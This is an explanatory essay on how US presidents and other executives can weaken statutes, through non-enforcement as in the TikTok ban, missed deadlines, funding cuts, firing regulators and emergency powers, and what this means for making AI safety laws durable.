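An executive can weaken a law without changing it by declining to enforce it. Donald Trump held back the 2024 US law on TikTok for a year, without asking Congress, by telling the Justice Department not to enforce it. By contrast, the European Commission had to ask Parliament and the Council before it could delay the AI Act's high-risk duties. An executive can also weaken a law by missing its deadlines, reading its text narrowly, withholding staff and money, or replacing the officials in charge.

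### The law on TikTok

Congress passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act in April 2024. Its supporters feared that TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, could give Americans' data to the Chinese government or let it shape what Americans watched. If ByteDance did not sell TikTok within 270 days, app stores and hosting companies could no longer lawfully carry it in the United States. The law, reproduced in the notes to Counsel Stack's *Prohibition on transfer of personally identifiable sensitive data of United States individuals*, sets a penalty of up to $5,000 for each American user who gained access to the app through a company's violation. TikTok had about 170 million American users, so a company's penalty could in theory reach $850 billion.

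The president could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, but only after certifying to Congress that a route to a sale existed, that there was evidence of significant progress and that binding agreements were in place. The attorney general "shall conduct investigations" into possible violations and "shall pursue enforcement" after finding one.

On 17 January 2025, the Supreme Court unanimously rejected TikTok's argument that the law violated the right to free speech, in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland*. The ban began two days later, on the last full day of Joe Biden's presidency, and his officials left enforcement to Trump. TikTok went offline for 14 hours before Trump said he would order a delay, according to ABC News' *TikTok finalizes deal to keep operating in US* (2026). He then signed five orders telling the Justice Department not to enforce the law. The last, the White House's *Saving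 TikTok While Protecting National Security*, describes the earlier four.

| Order signed | No enforcement until |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 5 April 2025 |
| 4 April 2025 | 19 June 2025 |
| 19 June 2025 | 17 September 2025 |
| 16 September 2025 | 16 December 2025 |
| 25 September 2025 | 23 January 2026 |

None of these was the extension the statute allows. A Brookings commentary argues that Trump avoided that extension because he would have had to certify progress that ByteDance had not made.

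Even after the first order, Apple and Google kept TikTok out of their app stores until mid-February 2025, by which time the Justice Department had given them written assurances. In the White House's *Extending the TikTok Enforcement Delay* (2025), Trump told the attorney general to write to each provider that there had been "no violation of the statute" and that it had no liability. Pam Bondi did so the next day. Her letters to Apple and Google, in the Justice Department's *Enforcement of the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act* (2025), go further than an ordinary promise not to sue, because the department also "irrevocably" gave up any claims it might have had. According to Lawfare, ten companies received such letters, including Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle.

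### How far does enforcement discretion go?

Bondi argued that Article II of the Constitution makes the president responsible for national security and foreign policy, that Trump had found an abrupt shutdown would interfere with those duties, and that the law was therefore "properly read" not to interfere with them. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok*, answered that the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce. The Supreme Court has let a president override Congress in foreign affairs, but the modern precedent, *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), concerned only the power to recognise foreign states and their borders. A court may also choose a reading that avoids a constitutional problem only if the text is ambiguous, and this text allowed one conditional extension of 90 days. Rozenshtein's argument is stronger, since Congress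 had plainly considered how much extra time a president should get.

The administration had a stronger argument in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the leading case on non-enforcement. Death row prisoners had asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop states from using drugs for lethal injection, a use the agency had never approved. The agency refused, and the Supreme Court held that judges should normally presume they cannot review such a refusal. The Court reasoned that an agency has to decide how to spend limited resources and which cases it can win, and that it does not use force against anyone by declining to act.

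Congress can overcome the presumption by writing enforcement guidelines into the statute. The Court also left open whether judges could review a general policy so extreme that the agency had in effect abdicated its duty. The TikTok orders come close to that description. The administration never claimed to lack resources, as Executive Functions' *Trump's Continuing Illegal Refusal to Enforce the TikTok Ban* points out, and it would have needed few, because only a handful of large companies were distributing the app, and they did so openly.

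Writing "shall" into a statute doesn't ensure that anyone can sue when the executive fails to act. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), two states complained that the Biden administration was not arresting immigrants whom a statute, using that word, required it to arrest. The Court held that the states could not sue, though it allowed that an extreme case might be different. A complaint procedure worked better in *Dunlop v. Bachowski* (1975). The labour secretary had to investigate complaints about union elections and sue if he found probable cause, and the Court let a defeated candidate obtain a written statement of the secretary's reasons, which a judge could then review. The TikTok law had similar wording on the attorney general's duties but no complaint procedure. An AI statute could include one and open it to people with an obvious stake, such as employees who report a skipped safety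 test.

The Constitution requires the president to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". In *Kendall v. United States* (1838), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that this duty implies a power to forbid the execution of laws. But the clause has no test for when a lawful choice of priorities becomes a refusal to carry out the law, and courts are reluctant to give orders to a president. Lawfare published a complaint that Trump had come close to claiming a general power to suspend statutes, a power English kings lost in 1689.

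### Why almost nobody could sue

To sue in federal court, a person needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. The delay had benefited the companies the law restrained and TikTok's users. Most people who worried about Chinese influence had only a general complaint about the government, which courts do not accept as an injury. TikTok's rivals may have lost advertising revenue, but one of them, YouTube, belongs to the same group as Google, which had received Bondi's assurances.

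OPB's *President Trump, Pam Bondi sued over sale of TikTok assets* (2026) reports that two software engineers with shares in Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, finally brought a challenge in March 2026. A former ByteDance employee joined them in April. The law requires any such challenge to be filed in one appeals court in Washington within 90 days. The government argued that the deadline had passed, since Trump's last reviewable act was the September 2025 order, and that shareholders could not sue over a company's losses. The plaintiffs counted the 90 days from January 2026, when Trump approved the final deal. In July the court left the government's motion to dismiss to the judges who will hear the whole case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump*, and by mid-November it had not ruled.

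Congress could also have objected, but mostly did not. The American Action Forum, a centre-right policy institute, noted after the third delay that few people seemed to care. Many members were reluctant to take a popular app away from their voters, which probably made this law unusually easy to ignore.

### How the TikTok case ended

The sale closed on 22 January 2026, a day before the last delay ran out. Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX together own 45 per cent of the new American company, according to Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026). ByteDance kept less than 20 per cent.

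Whether this satisfied the law is still disputed. A "qualified divestiture" must rule out any operational relationship with ByteDance, including cooperation on the algorithm that recommends videos. According to KTVZ, ByteDance's global business still runs e-commerce, advertising and marketing on the American platform. The plaintiffs allege that ByteDance also owns the algorithm and has a seat on the board. The White House had already said that the new company would control the algorithm and that security partners would retrain and monitor it. Congress had let the president decide whether a divestiture qualified, so the same official who had refused to enforce the law also decided whether ByteDance had complied with it. He did so four months before the deal closed.

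The law did have some effect, since ByteDance gave up most of its American business and might never have done so without the threat of a ban. The app stores also still face some risk of penalties. The government generally has five years to seek civil penalties, so a president who takes office in January 2029 could still bring a case over 2025. Rozenshtein doubts that Bondi's promises would bind that president. In an earlier article, *Trump's TikTok Executive Order and the Limits of Executive Non-Enforcement* (2025), he warned that courts rarely protect companies that rely on such promises. A long limitation period is therefore a modest safeguard against non-enforcement, because it gives a cautious company less reason to rely on one administration's promise.

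### Missed deadlines and narrow readings

When a statute can't work until an agency writes a rule, the agency may just not write it. In December 2020 Congress gave the White House budget office 270 days to issue guidance on how agencies use AI. The office issued it in March 2024, about two and a half years late.

The Administrative Procedure Act lets a judge order action that an agency has "unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court limited this power to specific steps that the law requires, such as issuing a named rule. A judge can set a deadline for the rule but cannot dictate its content, so a reluctant agency may still write a weak one. The Clean Air Act makes such suits easier by letting people sue the Environmental Protection Agency for failing to perform a mandatory duty, and campaigners have used that provision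 for decades to get court-ordered deadlines. Congress can also attach automatic consequences to a missed deadline.

British ministers can often lawfully delay a statute, since many acts take effect only when a minister signs a commencement order. The House of Lords limited this power in the *Fire Brigades Union* case (1995). The home secretary had declined to start a statutory compensation scheme for victims of crime and announced a cheaper one of his own. The judges held, by three to two, that he could wait but could not rule out ever starting Parliament's scheme. A parliament can prevent such delays by putting the starting date in the act.

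A narrow reading of a statute is harder to spot. Suppose a statute requires safety tests before a developer makes a frontier model "available to the public". Officials could decide that a model offered to 500 corporate customers is not available to the public, and the developer would not have to test it. Since *Loper Bright*, judges decide for themselves what such words mean, but only if someone brings a case.

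*Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) is the best-known example of a successful challenge. The Environmental Protection Agency had refused to limit greenhouse gases from cars, partly because it did not regard them as "air pollutants". The Supreme Court ruled five to four that they were. Massachusetts had standing to sue because it was losing coastline, and it had a decision to challenge because campaign groups had formally petitioned the agency to act. A right to petition for a ruling, with a deadline for the answer, would also give critics of an AI regulator a decision to challenge.

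A court's power to review a decision also depends partly on whom the statute names to make it. The Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the president is not an "agency" under the Administrative Procedure Act, so a challenger cannot use that act to contest his findings. If Congress had told the Commerce Department, instead of the president, to decide what counted as a qualified divestiture, Commerce would have had to give reasons that a court could review.

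### Money and staff

A president who refuses to spend money that Congress has appropriated is impounding it. After Richard Nixon impounded funds on a large scale, Congress passed the Impoundment Control Act of 1974. Under the act, a president who wants to cancel spending must ask Congress and may hold the money for 45 days of its session while it decides. If Congress does nothing, he must release the money. He may delay spending for reasons such as efficiency, but not because he dislikes the policy.

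The 1974 act is weakest at the end of the financial year. In August 2025 Trump asked Congress to cancel $4.9 billion in foreign aid so late that much of the money would expire before the 45 days were up. A district judge ordered the government to spend it. The Supreme Court suspended that order in September, ruling provisionally that the act probably prevents private groups from suing in this way. The Government Accountability Office can sue, but it has done so only once, in 1975. Congress can make this tactic less effective by appropriating money that stays available for several years or indefinitely.

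Staff cuts can do as much damage, and statutes seldom specify how many people an agency must employ. In July 2025 the Supreme Court let the Education Department dismiss nearly 1,400 employees while a lawsuit continued, although states had argued that the department could no longer perform its legal duties. A regulator of frontier AI would be even more vulnerable to such cuts, because it would need a few dozen people who can evaluate the most advanced models, and developers would readily hire them. The government's existing testing unit, the renamed AI Safety Institute, has no founding statute that could be used to challenge cuts.

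Congress can fund a regulator through fees on the companies it supervises, as it does for the main regulator of national banks. The agency then does not depend on an annual vote, and a president has no appropriation to withhold. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau similarly draws its money from the Federal Reserve, an arrangement the Supreme Court upheld in 2024.

This gives an agency only limited protection from its own head. In February 2025 the bureau's acting director, Russell Vought, who also ran the White House budget office, requested no money for the next quarter. That November the administration adopted a new reading of the statute, that the Federal Reserve had no "earnings" to hand over because it had been running losses. A district judge rejected that reading in December. A statute can partly reduce the risk by setting the amount of the fee and the duties it must fund, so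 that the money doesn't depend on a request from the director. Fees from frontier developers would carry another risk, since perhaps half a dozen companies would supply most of the regulator's budget and could press for gentler treatment.

### Who can fire the regulator?

For more than a century, Congress tried to shield some regulators by limiting the grounds on which presidents could dismiss them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, had five commissioners with seven-year terms. A president could remove one only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court upheld that limit because it considered the commission's work closer to that of a court or legislature than to that of the executive.

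Trump fired both Democratic commissioners in March 2025, leaving two Republicans, according to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (2026). He told them only that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued, and a district judge ordered her reinstatement, but the Supreme Court ruled for Trump by six votes to three on 29 June 2026. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the president must be able to remove officials who exercise his power, because only then do they answer to him and he to the voters. The Court overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. Texas Public Radio's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent accused the majority of turning the duty to execute the laws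 into "a license to act in defiance of those very laws".

The ruling directly covers only the FTC, but dozens of other agencies have similar protections, which the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) describes as precarious. The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve, citing its distinct history, and on the same day let Fed governor Lisa Cook stay in office while her case continued. The Court did not settle whether a president may directly dismiss officials whom agency heads appoint. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the opinion was broad enough to give Trump direct control over virtually all federal employees.

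Congress therefore almost certainly cannot create an AI regulator that is both powerful and independent of the president. Under the Court's test, an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a mandate from Congress against private parties. Writing binding rules, deciding cases and suing in the government's name all count as executive power. A commission that licensed frontier models or fined developers would do most of these things, so a president could fire its members for being too strict with a favoured company or too lenient with a disfavoured one.

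Congress could still set up a body to help with its own work, which Roberts expressly allowed, according to Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers*. Such a body could test models with developers' consent, examine how agencies apply the law and publish its findings, but it could not order a company to hold a model back.

Congress could also set voting rules for a commission. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a quorum or a supermajority, so that the president's party would need a vote from the other side. That would make it hard for a commission to repeal a safeguard. But a president can now fire the members from the other party, and a commission without enough members can neither repeal a rule nor enforce one. These voting rules therefore suit a safeguard that works without further decisions, but work poorly for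 one that depends on the commission approving each model.

The European Union still protects regulators from dismissal in some fields. In *Commission v Hungary* (2014), the Court of Justice held that Hungary had broken EU law by ending its data protection supervisor's term early. The AI Act also requires national authorities to act independently. The AI Office is less protected because it is part of the Commission, the executive that proposed delaying the high-risk duties.

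### Enforcers outside the president's control

The TikTok law had a single enforcer, and Trump relied on this in his orders, describing any attempt by states or private parties to enforce the law as an encroachment on the executive. Congress has often let others enforce federal laws too. State attorneys general, most of whom are elected, can bring cases under the federal law on children's online privacy, and a president cannot fire them. California relies on its attorney general to enforce SB 53.

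A second enforcer also avoids most of the problem created by *Heckler*. It is very hard to make the government sue a company, but a state or person whom Congress has authorised can sue the company directly. That plaintiff still needs standing in federal court, and *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) strictly limits Congress's power to grant standing by statute.

TransUnion, a credit-reporting company, had wrongly flagged thousands of people as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. A class of 8,185 people sued under a federal statute. TransUnion had sent the false alert to other businesses in 1,853 cases, and the Court held by five to four that only those people could claim damages for it. The Court found that the breach had caused the other 6,332 no concrete harm, because nobody outside the company had seen the alert. Congress can therefore give people a right,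 but it cannot make every violation of that right count as an injury.

This limit is a serious problem for the many AI safeguards meant to prevent harm before it happens. A job applicant unlawfully rejected by an automated system can sue over the lost opportunity, but when a developer skips a required test of whether its model could help someone make biological weapons, nobody has been harmed yet. A serious and imminent risk can justify an injunction, but a court might well find the danger too speculative.

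Citizen suits do not remove the problem. Several environmental statutes let private citizens sue a polluter, usually after giving the government 60 days to act first. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), the Supreme Court held that people suing under a statute open to "any person" must still show a personal injury. Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that without this requirement, Congress could transfer the president's duty to see the laws executed to the courts. In *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), the Court accepted that people who had stopped using a polluted river were injured. It is difficult to think of a comparable injury from an untested AI model.

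People can avoid the federal standing rules by suing in state courts, which those rules do not bind. A 2008 Illinois law requires companies to get people's consent before collecting their biometric data, and anyone whose rights a company violates can sue. The American Civil Liberties Union sued Clearview AI under this law in an Illinois state court, because Clearview had built a facial recognition database from billions of online photographs. In a 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed to stop selling most private companies access to the database anywhere in the country, which no federal agency had achieved.

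The same law is also the best evidence for the objection that private suits are costly. It sets damages of $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless one. In a 2023 case against the hamburger chain White Castle, whose employees logged in with fingerprints, the Illinois Supreme Court held that a company could owe these damages for every scan. White Castle estimated its possible liability at more than $17 billion. Legislators amended the law in 2024 so that each person can recover once. Companies facing very large claims often settle even when the claims are weak, and individual class members may receive a few hundred dollars.

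Texas lets only its attorney general enforce its biometric law. This avoided weak private claims, but the office did not bring its first case until 2022, more than a decade after the law took effect. It won $1.4 billion from Meta in 2024. An elected attorney general can leave a law unenforced for years, much as a president can. But if a federal statute let all fifty state attorneys general enforce it, only one would need to bring a case.

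The costs depend largely on the remedy. For duties that apply before release, Congress could let state attorneys general seek an injunction and modest penalties, and reserve private damages for people a system has actually harmed. It could let courts award legal fees to successful plaintiffs, so that valid cases with small damages are still worth bringing, and cap damages per person to avoid another case like White Castle. These suits alone would rarely stop a dangerous release, because a plaintiff first has to learn that a developer skipped a test, and at present the developer and the federal government hold most of that information.

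## How do constitutions and amendment procedures change the risk?

When nobody can sue over a weakened safeguard, only the legislature can force the executive to restore it. In the United States, a president can change a rule with one signature, but Congress needs a new statute to reverse him, and he can veto it. Until 1983, many statutes let Congress overturn executive actions without the president's signature.

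### How Congress lost its own veto

From the 1930s, Congress often gave the executive a power on condition that one or both houses could cancel any use of it by a simple vote, a device called the legislative veto. One immigration law let the attorney general stop a deportation, and let either house overrule him. An immigration judge used the attorney general's power to let Jagdish Rai Chadha, a student who had overstayed his visa, remain in the country. In December 1975 the House of Representatives reversed that decision for Chadha and several others. Members voted without a printed text of the resolution, according to the opinion on FindLaw.

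In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down this veto by seven votes to two. Chief Justice Warren Burger reasoned that the House had legislated, because it had changed the legal rights of people outside Congress. Congress can legislate only if both houses pass the same text and send it to the president. The Court left the rest of the statute in place, so the attorney general kept his power and Congress lost its check on it. Justice Lewis Powell, who wanted a narrower ruling, noted that Congress had written such vetoes into hundreds of statutes.

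If Congress let the Commerce Department raise a compute threshold by regulation, it could not let either the House or the Senate cancel the increase on its own. The European Parliament can cancel a delegated act on its own, and the House of Lords can do the same to most British statutory instruments.

Burger mentioned two substitutes that remain lawful. Congress can require the executive to report a change and wait before putting it into effect, or it can put a time limit on the power itself. A waiting period helps only if Congress can pass a bill blocking the change in time, and the president can veto that bill. A time limit is stronger because the power ends unless Congress renews it.

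### The votes needed to reverse a president

Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 of 435 representatives and 67 of 100 senators if every member votes. So 34 senators, or 146 representatives, can keep an executive amendment in place even if everyone else in Congress wants to reverse it.

Many bills fail under the Senate's 60-vote rule before they can reach a veto. In July 2026, the annual defence bill stalled when senators voted 50 to 46 to move it forward, short of the 60 votes it needed, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

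The November 2026 elections gave Democrats their largest House majority since 1990. They had won 260 seats by 4 December, with two Louisiana seats still to be decided in runoffs on 12 December, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Democrat Jake Johnson wins Minnesota U.S. House district following recount* (2026). Democrats and allied independents will hold 56 Senate seats, according to The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026).

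| | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Votes to pass a bill | 218 | 51 |
| Votes to end debate on most bills | No equivalent | 60 |
| Votes to override a veto | 290 | 67 |
| Democratic seats from January 2027 | 260 to 262 | 56 |
| Republican votes needed for an override | 28 to 30 | 11 |

Eleven senators would be a quarter of the Senate's Republicans. Before the election, Trump threatened to veto every bill a Democratic Congress sent him. He softened a little on 20 November, suggesting he could cooperate with Democrats on healthcare, according to The Rio Times' *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (2026).

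Congress rarely overrides a veto, but it did so to pass the defence bill that contained the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act. Trump vetoed the bill in December 2020 over the legal protections of online platforms and the renaming of military bases, among other things. The House overrode him by 322 to 87 and the Senate by 81 to 13. The act included the statutory definition of AI that Trump asked his science adviser to reconsider in 2026.

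### Can Congress take a power back?

Congress can give a president a new power by a simple majority, and he will usually sign the bill. To take the power back, Congress will probably need two-thirds of both houses to override his veto, because few presidents want to lose power. Justice Neil Gorsuch calls this imbalance the "retrieval problem". In his concurring opinion in the Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), he argued that courts should therefore demand clear wording before they find an extraordinary power in a statute. An article on Lawfare applies his reasoning to civilian export controls, among other powers.

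*Delegation Running Ratchet*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, shows that the problem depends on who holds the power. It is worst when Congress gives a power to the president or to officials he can dismiss. Independent commissions used to be a partial exception, since a president had less reason to defend powers he did not control, but *Trump v. Slaughter* has largely ended their independence. The problem does not arise with powers Congress gives to courts, states or its own agencies, because none of them can veto a bill.

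Dreeben, Sanchez and O'Brien-Powers (2026), in *Congress Has More Power Than It Thinks*, argue that Gorsuch overstates the difficulty. In 2025 Congress repealed two old authorisations for war in Iraq through a defence act that passed the Senate by 77 to 20 and the House by 312 to 112. In 2011 Barack Obama signed limits on moving prisoners out of Guantánamo Bay to keep government funding from lapsing. In 2023 Joe Biden signed a resolution ending the Covid-19 emergency, although the House had passed it by only 229 to 197.

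These examples show that Congress can recover a power when the president no longer needs it or wants something else more. The Iraq authorisations dated from 1991 and 2002, and Biden had already announced that the Covid emergency would end a month later. When Congress voted in 2019 to end the emergency that Trump was using to pay for a border wall, he vetoed the resolution and Congress failed to override the veto. Dreeben and colleagues also describe how Democrats refused for 76 days in 2026 to fund the Department of Homeland Security without limits on immigration enforcement, but did not get those limits.

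For AI rules, Congress's control of the budget would work best against actions the executive takes, such as approving waivers or chip exports. Congress could refuse to fund the staff who approve them, and a president cannot obtain money by vetoing a spending bill. Budget control would work poorly against non-enforcement, which costs almost nothing.

Investigations need only a majority. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) predicts that the new Congress will use hearings and subpoenas to examine the Commerce Department's decisions on chip exports and the changes at the government's AI testing unit. Such investigations could uncover evidence for lawsuits and embarrass officials who weaken a safeguard, but they would not restore the safeguard.

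### What emergency powers can do to an AI statute

A president may also claim that an emergency lets him depart from a statute. The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. In 1947, Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents such a power. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that Truman had acted unlawfully.

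Courts now mostly follow Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion in that case. Under it, a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised what he does, less certain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he acts against Congress's will. If a statute required developers to test frontier models before release, a president's power would be weakest if he ordered a company to skip the tests, citing only his own constitutional powers.

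*Youngstown* is less useful against a president who declines to act. The steel companies lost control of their mills and could sue at once, while Trump's refusal to enforce the TikTok law left almost nobody with a clear injury to sue over.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president more options. He can require companies to fill defence orders before others, direct scarce materials to chosen uses and demand information, as Biden did from AI developers. He could use the act to make a developer supply a model to the military first, but not to repeal or suspend an AI statute. However, section 707 protects companies from damages and penalties for complying with an order. If the government demanded a model within a week and the tests required by another statute took a month, the developer could cite section 707 as a defence for skipping them. I is uncertain how a court would rule,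 but Congress could settle the conflict in advance by stating in the AI statute which duty prevails.

Most of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress extends it, as it does every few years, so Congress can take back those powers by letting them lapse. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) has no expiry date. Under IEEPA, a president who declares an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad can investigate, regulate or block transactions in which foreigners have an interest.

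Trump used IEEPA in 2025 to impose tariffs. He raised one rate on Chinese goods from 34 to 84 per cent, and the next day to 125 per cent. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three, in *Learning Resources*, that the power to "regulate" imports does not include the power to tax them. Chief Justice John Roberts also wrote that courts should not read emergency laws more generously when a president claims a vast power, but only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined that part. The three liberal justices in the majority thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough to decide the case.

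The ruling left the rest of IEEPA intact, so a president can still use it to add restrictions to those in an AI statute, for example by barring some foreign customers from American computing services. But Congress has exempted "informational materials" from IEEPA, and in 2020 judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. A developer could argue that the exemption also covers a model's outputs, or even its weights.

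IEEPA would be much less help to a president who wanted to loosen an AI statute. The president can license a transaction he has blocked under IEEPA, but none of the powers it lists lets him excuse a developer from a duty in another law. After *Learning Resources*, a court is unlikely to find such a power in general words like "regulate". An emergency exception inside the AI statute would be a bigger threat to the safeguard, because the president could then rely on explicit text from Congress.

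Such exceptions can also last a long time. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 originally let Congress end an emergency without the president's agreement. After *Chadha*, Congress had to replace that procedure with a resolution the president can veto. The first emergency declared under IEEPA, over the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979, is still in force.

### Britain, Germany and California

Britain had its own steel dispute in April 2025, when the Chinese owner of the Scunthorpe steelworks was preparing to close the blast furnaces. The government recalled Parliament on a Saturday, and by that evening a new act let ministers direct the company. Truman had no comparable way to get a statute within a day.

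A British government with a majority in the House of Commons can usually pass what it wants, and the House of Lords can delay most bills by only about a year. In 2024 Labour won 411 of the 650 seats with about a third of the vote. The government still depends on its own members, who forced it to drop much of a welfare bill in July 2025. Even so, a statute protects a safeguard from the executive less in Britain than in the United States. A new British government can also restore a lost safeguard more easily than a new Congress can.

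Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, limits how much lawmaking power parliament can give ministers. Under Article 80, a statute that lets ministers make regulations must specify the content, purpose and extent of that power. The drafters were reacting partly to the Enabling Act of 1933, which had let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament. The Federal Constitutional Court asks whether people can foresee from the statute how the government will use its power. In 2016 it struck down the part of a beef-labelling law that let a ministry decide by regulation which breaches of EU rules were crimes.

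This test is stricter than the nondelegation rule that American courts apply. A German statute that left a compute threshold blank, as South Korea's does, would be vulnerable unless it explained what the threshold was for. Opponents would also find it easier to bring a case, since a quarter of the members of the Bundestag, the lower house, can ask the court to review a statute or regulation without showing that it harmed them. For AI, though, Article 80 matters mostly for the German laws that help apply the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's powers under the Act depend on Article 290 of the EU treaty.

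California voters can pass statutes directly, and the state constitution bars the legislature from amending or repealing those statutes unless voters agree or the statute itself allows it. Proposition 24, a privacy law that voters approved in 2020, lets the legislature amend it by a simple majority, but only if the amendments are consistent with the law's purpose and further it.

California's courts enforce such conditions. Proposition 103, an earlier measure that regulated insurance prices, also allowed only amendments that furthered its purposes. When the legislature exempted one kind of insurance from part of it, the state's supreme court struck down the exemption in *Amwest v. Wilson* (1995). By the same reasoning, lawmakers could clarify a privacy right in Proposition 24 but would struggle to exempt AI developers from it.

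The protection is weaker against the executive. Proposition 24 created a privacy agency and required it to write rules on automated decisions. In 2025, after businesses and Governor Gavin Newsom objected, the agency narrowed its draft rules without any amendment to the text voters had passed. Among other changes, the rules would no longer cover systems that merely assist a human decision-maker.

Companies can use ballot measures too. In 2020 Uber, Lyft and other firms spent more than $200 million on California's Proposition 22, which let them treat their drivers as contractors instead of employees. The legislature needs a seven-eighths vote to amend it. An AI company could try to protect a weak rule the same way.

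### Can a legislature bind its successors?

Congress cannot normally give a statute this kind of protection itself. One legislature may not bind the next, and if two statutes conflict, the later one prevails. In *Newton v. Commissioners* (1879), the Supreme Court held that Ohio's legislature could move a county seat from the town of Canfield even though an earlier law had "permanently established" it there. If Congress declared that only a two-thirds vote could repeal a testing duty, a later Congress could repeal both the declaration and the duty by the usual procedure.

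In *Legislative Entrenchment*, Posner and Vermeule (2002) argued that the law should abandon this rule. They imagined a statute that bans bicycles from a park and adds that only a two-thirds majority may repeal the ban. The two-thirds requirement would also have to cover its own repeal, or a later simple majority could repeal it first and then the ban. They thought such laws could let a government borrow more cheaply, because lenders would know that the next government could not easily repudiate the debt, and could help people plan further ahead, because the law would be more stable. On that argument, a developer would have more reason to invest in testing if it expected the duty to test to last.

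Other law professors defended the traditional rule, including Roberts (not the chief justice) and Chemerinsky (2003) in *Entrenchment of Ordinary Legislation*. One common argument is that the Constitution names the few decisions that need more than a majority, such as veto overrides and treaties, which implies that a majority is enough for ordinary laws. Another is the democratic objection that entrenchment frustrates present majorities, though it also makes law more predictable, as Gilbert (2019) notes in *The Law and Economics of Entrenchment*. American courts have kept the rule.

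Posner and Vermeule themselves raise a difficulty that matters more in practice for AI safeguards. A later legislature could leave the bicycle ban in place but order the park police to concentrate on litter. They answer that courts have to recognise evasions of every kind of law. But the Commerce Department did much the same when it told its staff not to enforce the AI diffusion rule, and no court ruled on that decision. A two-thirds requirement would restrain future legislators without making any official enforce the law. It would also make it harder for Congress to correct the statute's mistakes, such as by removing a waiver power that presidents had abused.

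*Adrian Vermeule Reviews "A Republic of Statutes"* points out that Congress could repeal even the Voting Rights Act or the Administrative Procedure Act by the same procedure and majorities it needed to pass them. In practice, though, the hurdles that stop Congress from reversing an executive amendment also help keep a safeguard's text in the statute book, since 41 senators can normally block its repeal. This protection is not fully secure, because a simple majority of senators can change the 60-vote practice, as they did for most nominations in 2013 and for Supreme Court nominations in 2017.

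A constitutional amendment would be far more secure than a statute, but it isn't a realistic way to protect AI safeguards in the United States. Supporters with enough votes in Congress to propose an amendment could instead pass a statute over the president's veto, without needing approval from 38 states. The states last ratified an amendment in 1992, and Congress had proposed it in 1789.

Other constitutions are easier to change. In California, a simple majority of voters can amend the state constitution, although federal law can override the result. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it against misuse of technology. In 2023, its supreme court relied partly on the new clause when it ordered Emotiv, an American maker of brain-scanning headsets, to delete a former senator's data.

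The Chilean clause states a principle and leaves the details to ordinary law, as the proposed Greek clause on AI would. A court can apply such a principle to one person's data, but could hardly use it to decide which models need testing, or at what compute threshold. A constitution could name a threshold, but the number would soon be out of date and very hard to correct. A rule about who may change safeguards, and how, would stay relevant longer. Germany's Article 80 has limited delegation since 1949 without mentioning any particular technology.

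## Can state AI laws hold when the federal executive opposes them?

A US president cannot amend, waive or veto a state statute. The Constitution has no clause like Germany's Article 80, but it divides power between the federal government and the states. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier developers. In December 2025 Donald Trump ordered a campaign against state AI laws through lawsuits, grant conditions and agency statements. By late November 2026 the campaign had not produced a court ruling against any of these laws, though Colorado had rewritten its AI law while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over it.

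### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning, and puts heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), these large developers must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

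A large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a frontier model, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. Every frontier developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Employees who assess these risks can warn the state attorney general, and can sue if their employer retaliates. Only the attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

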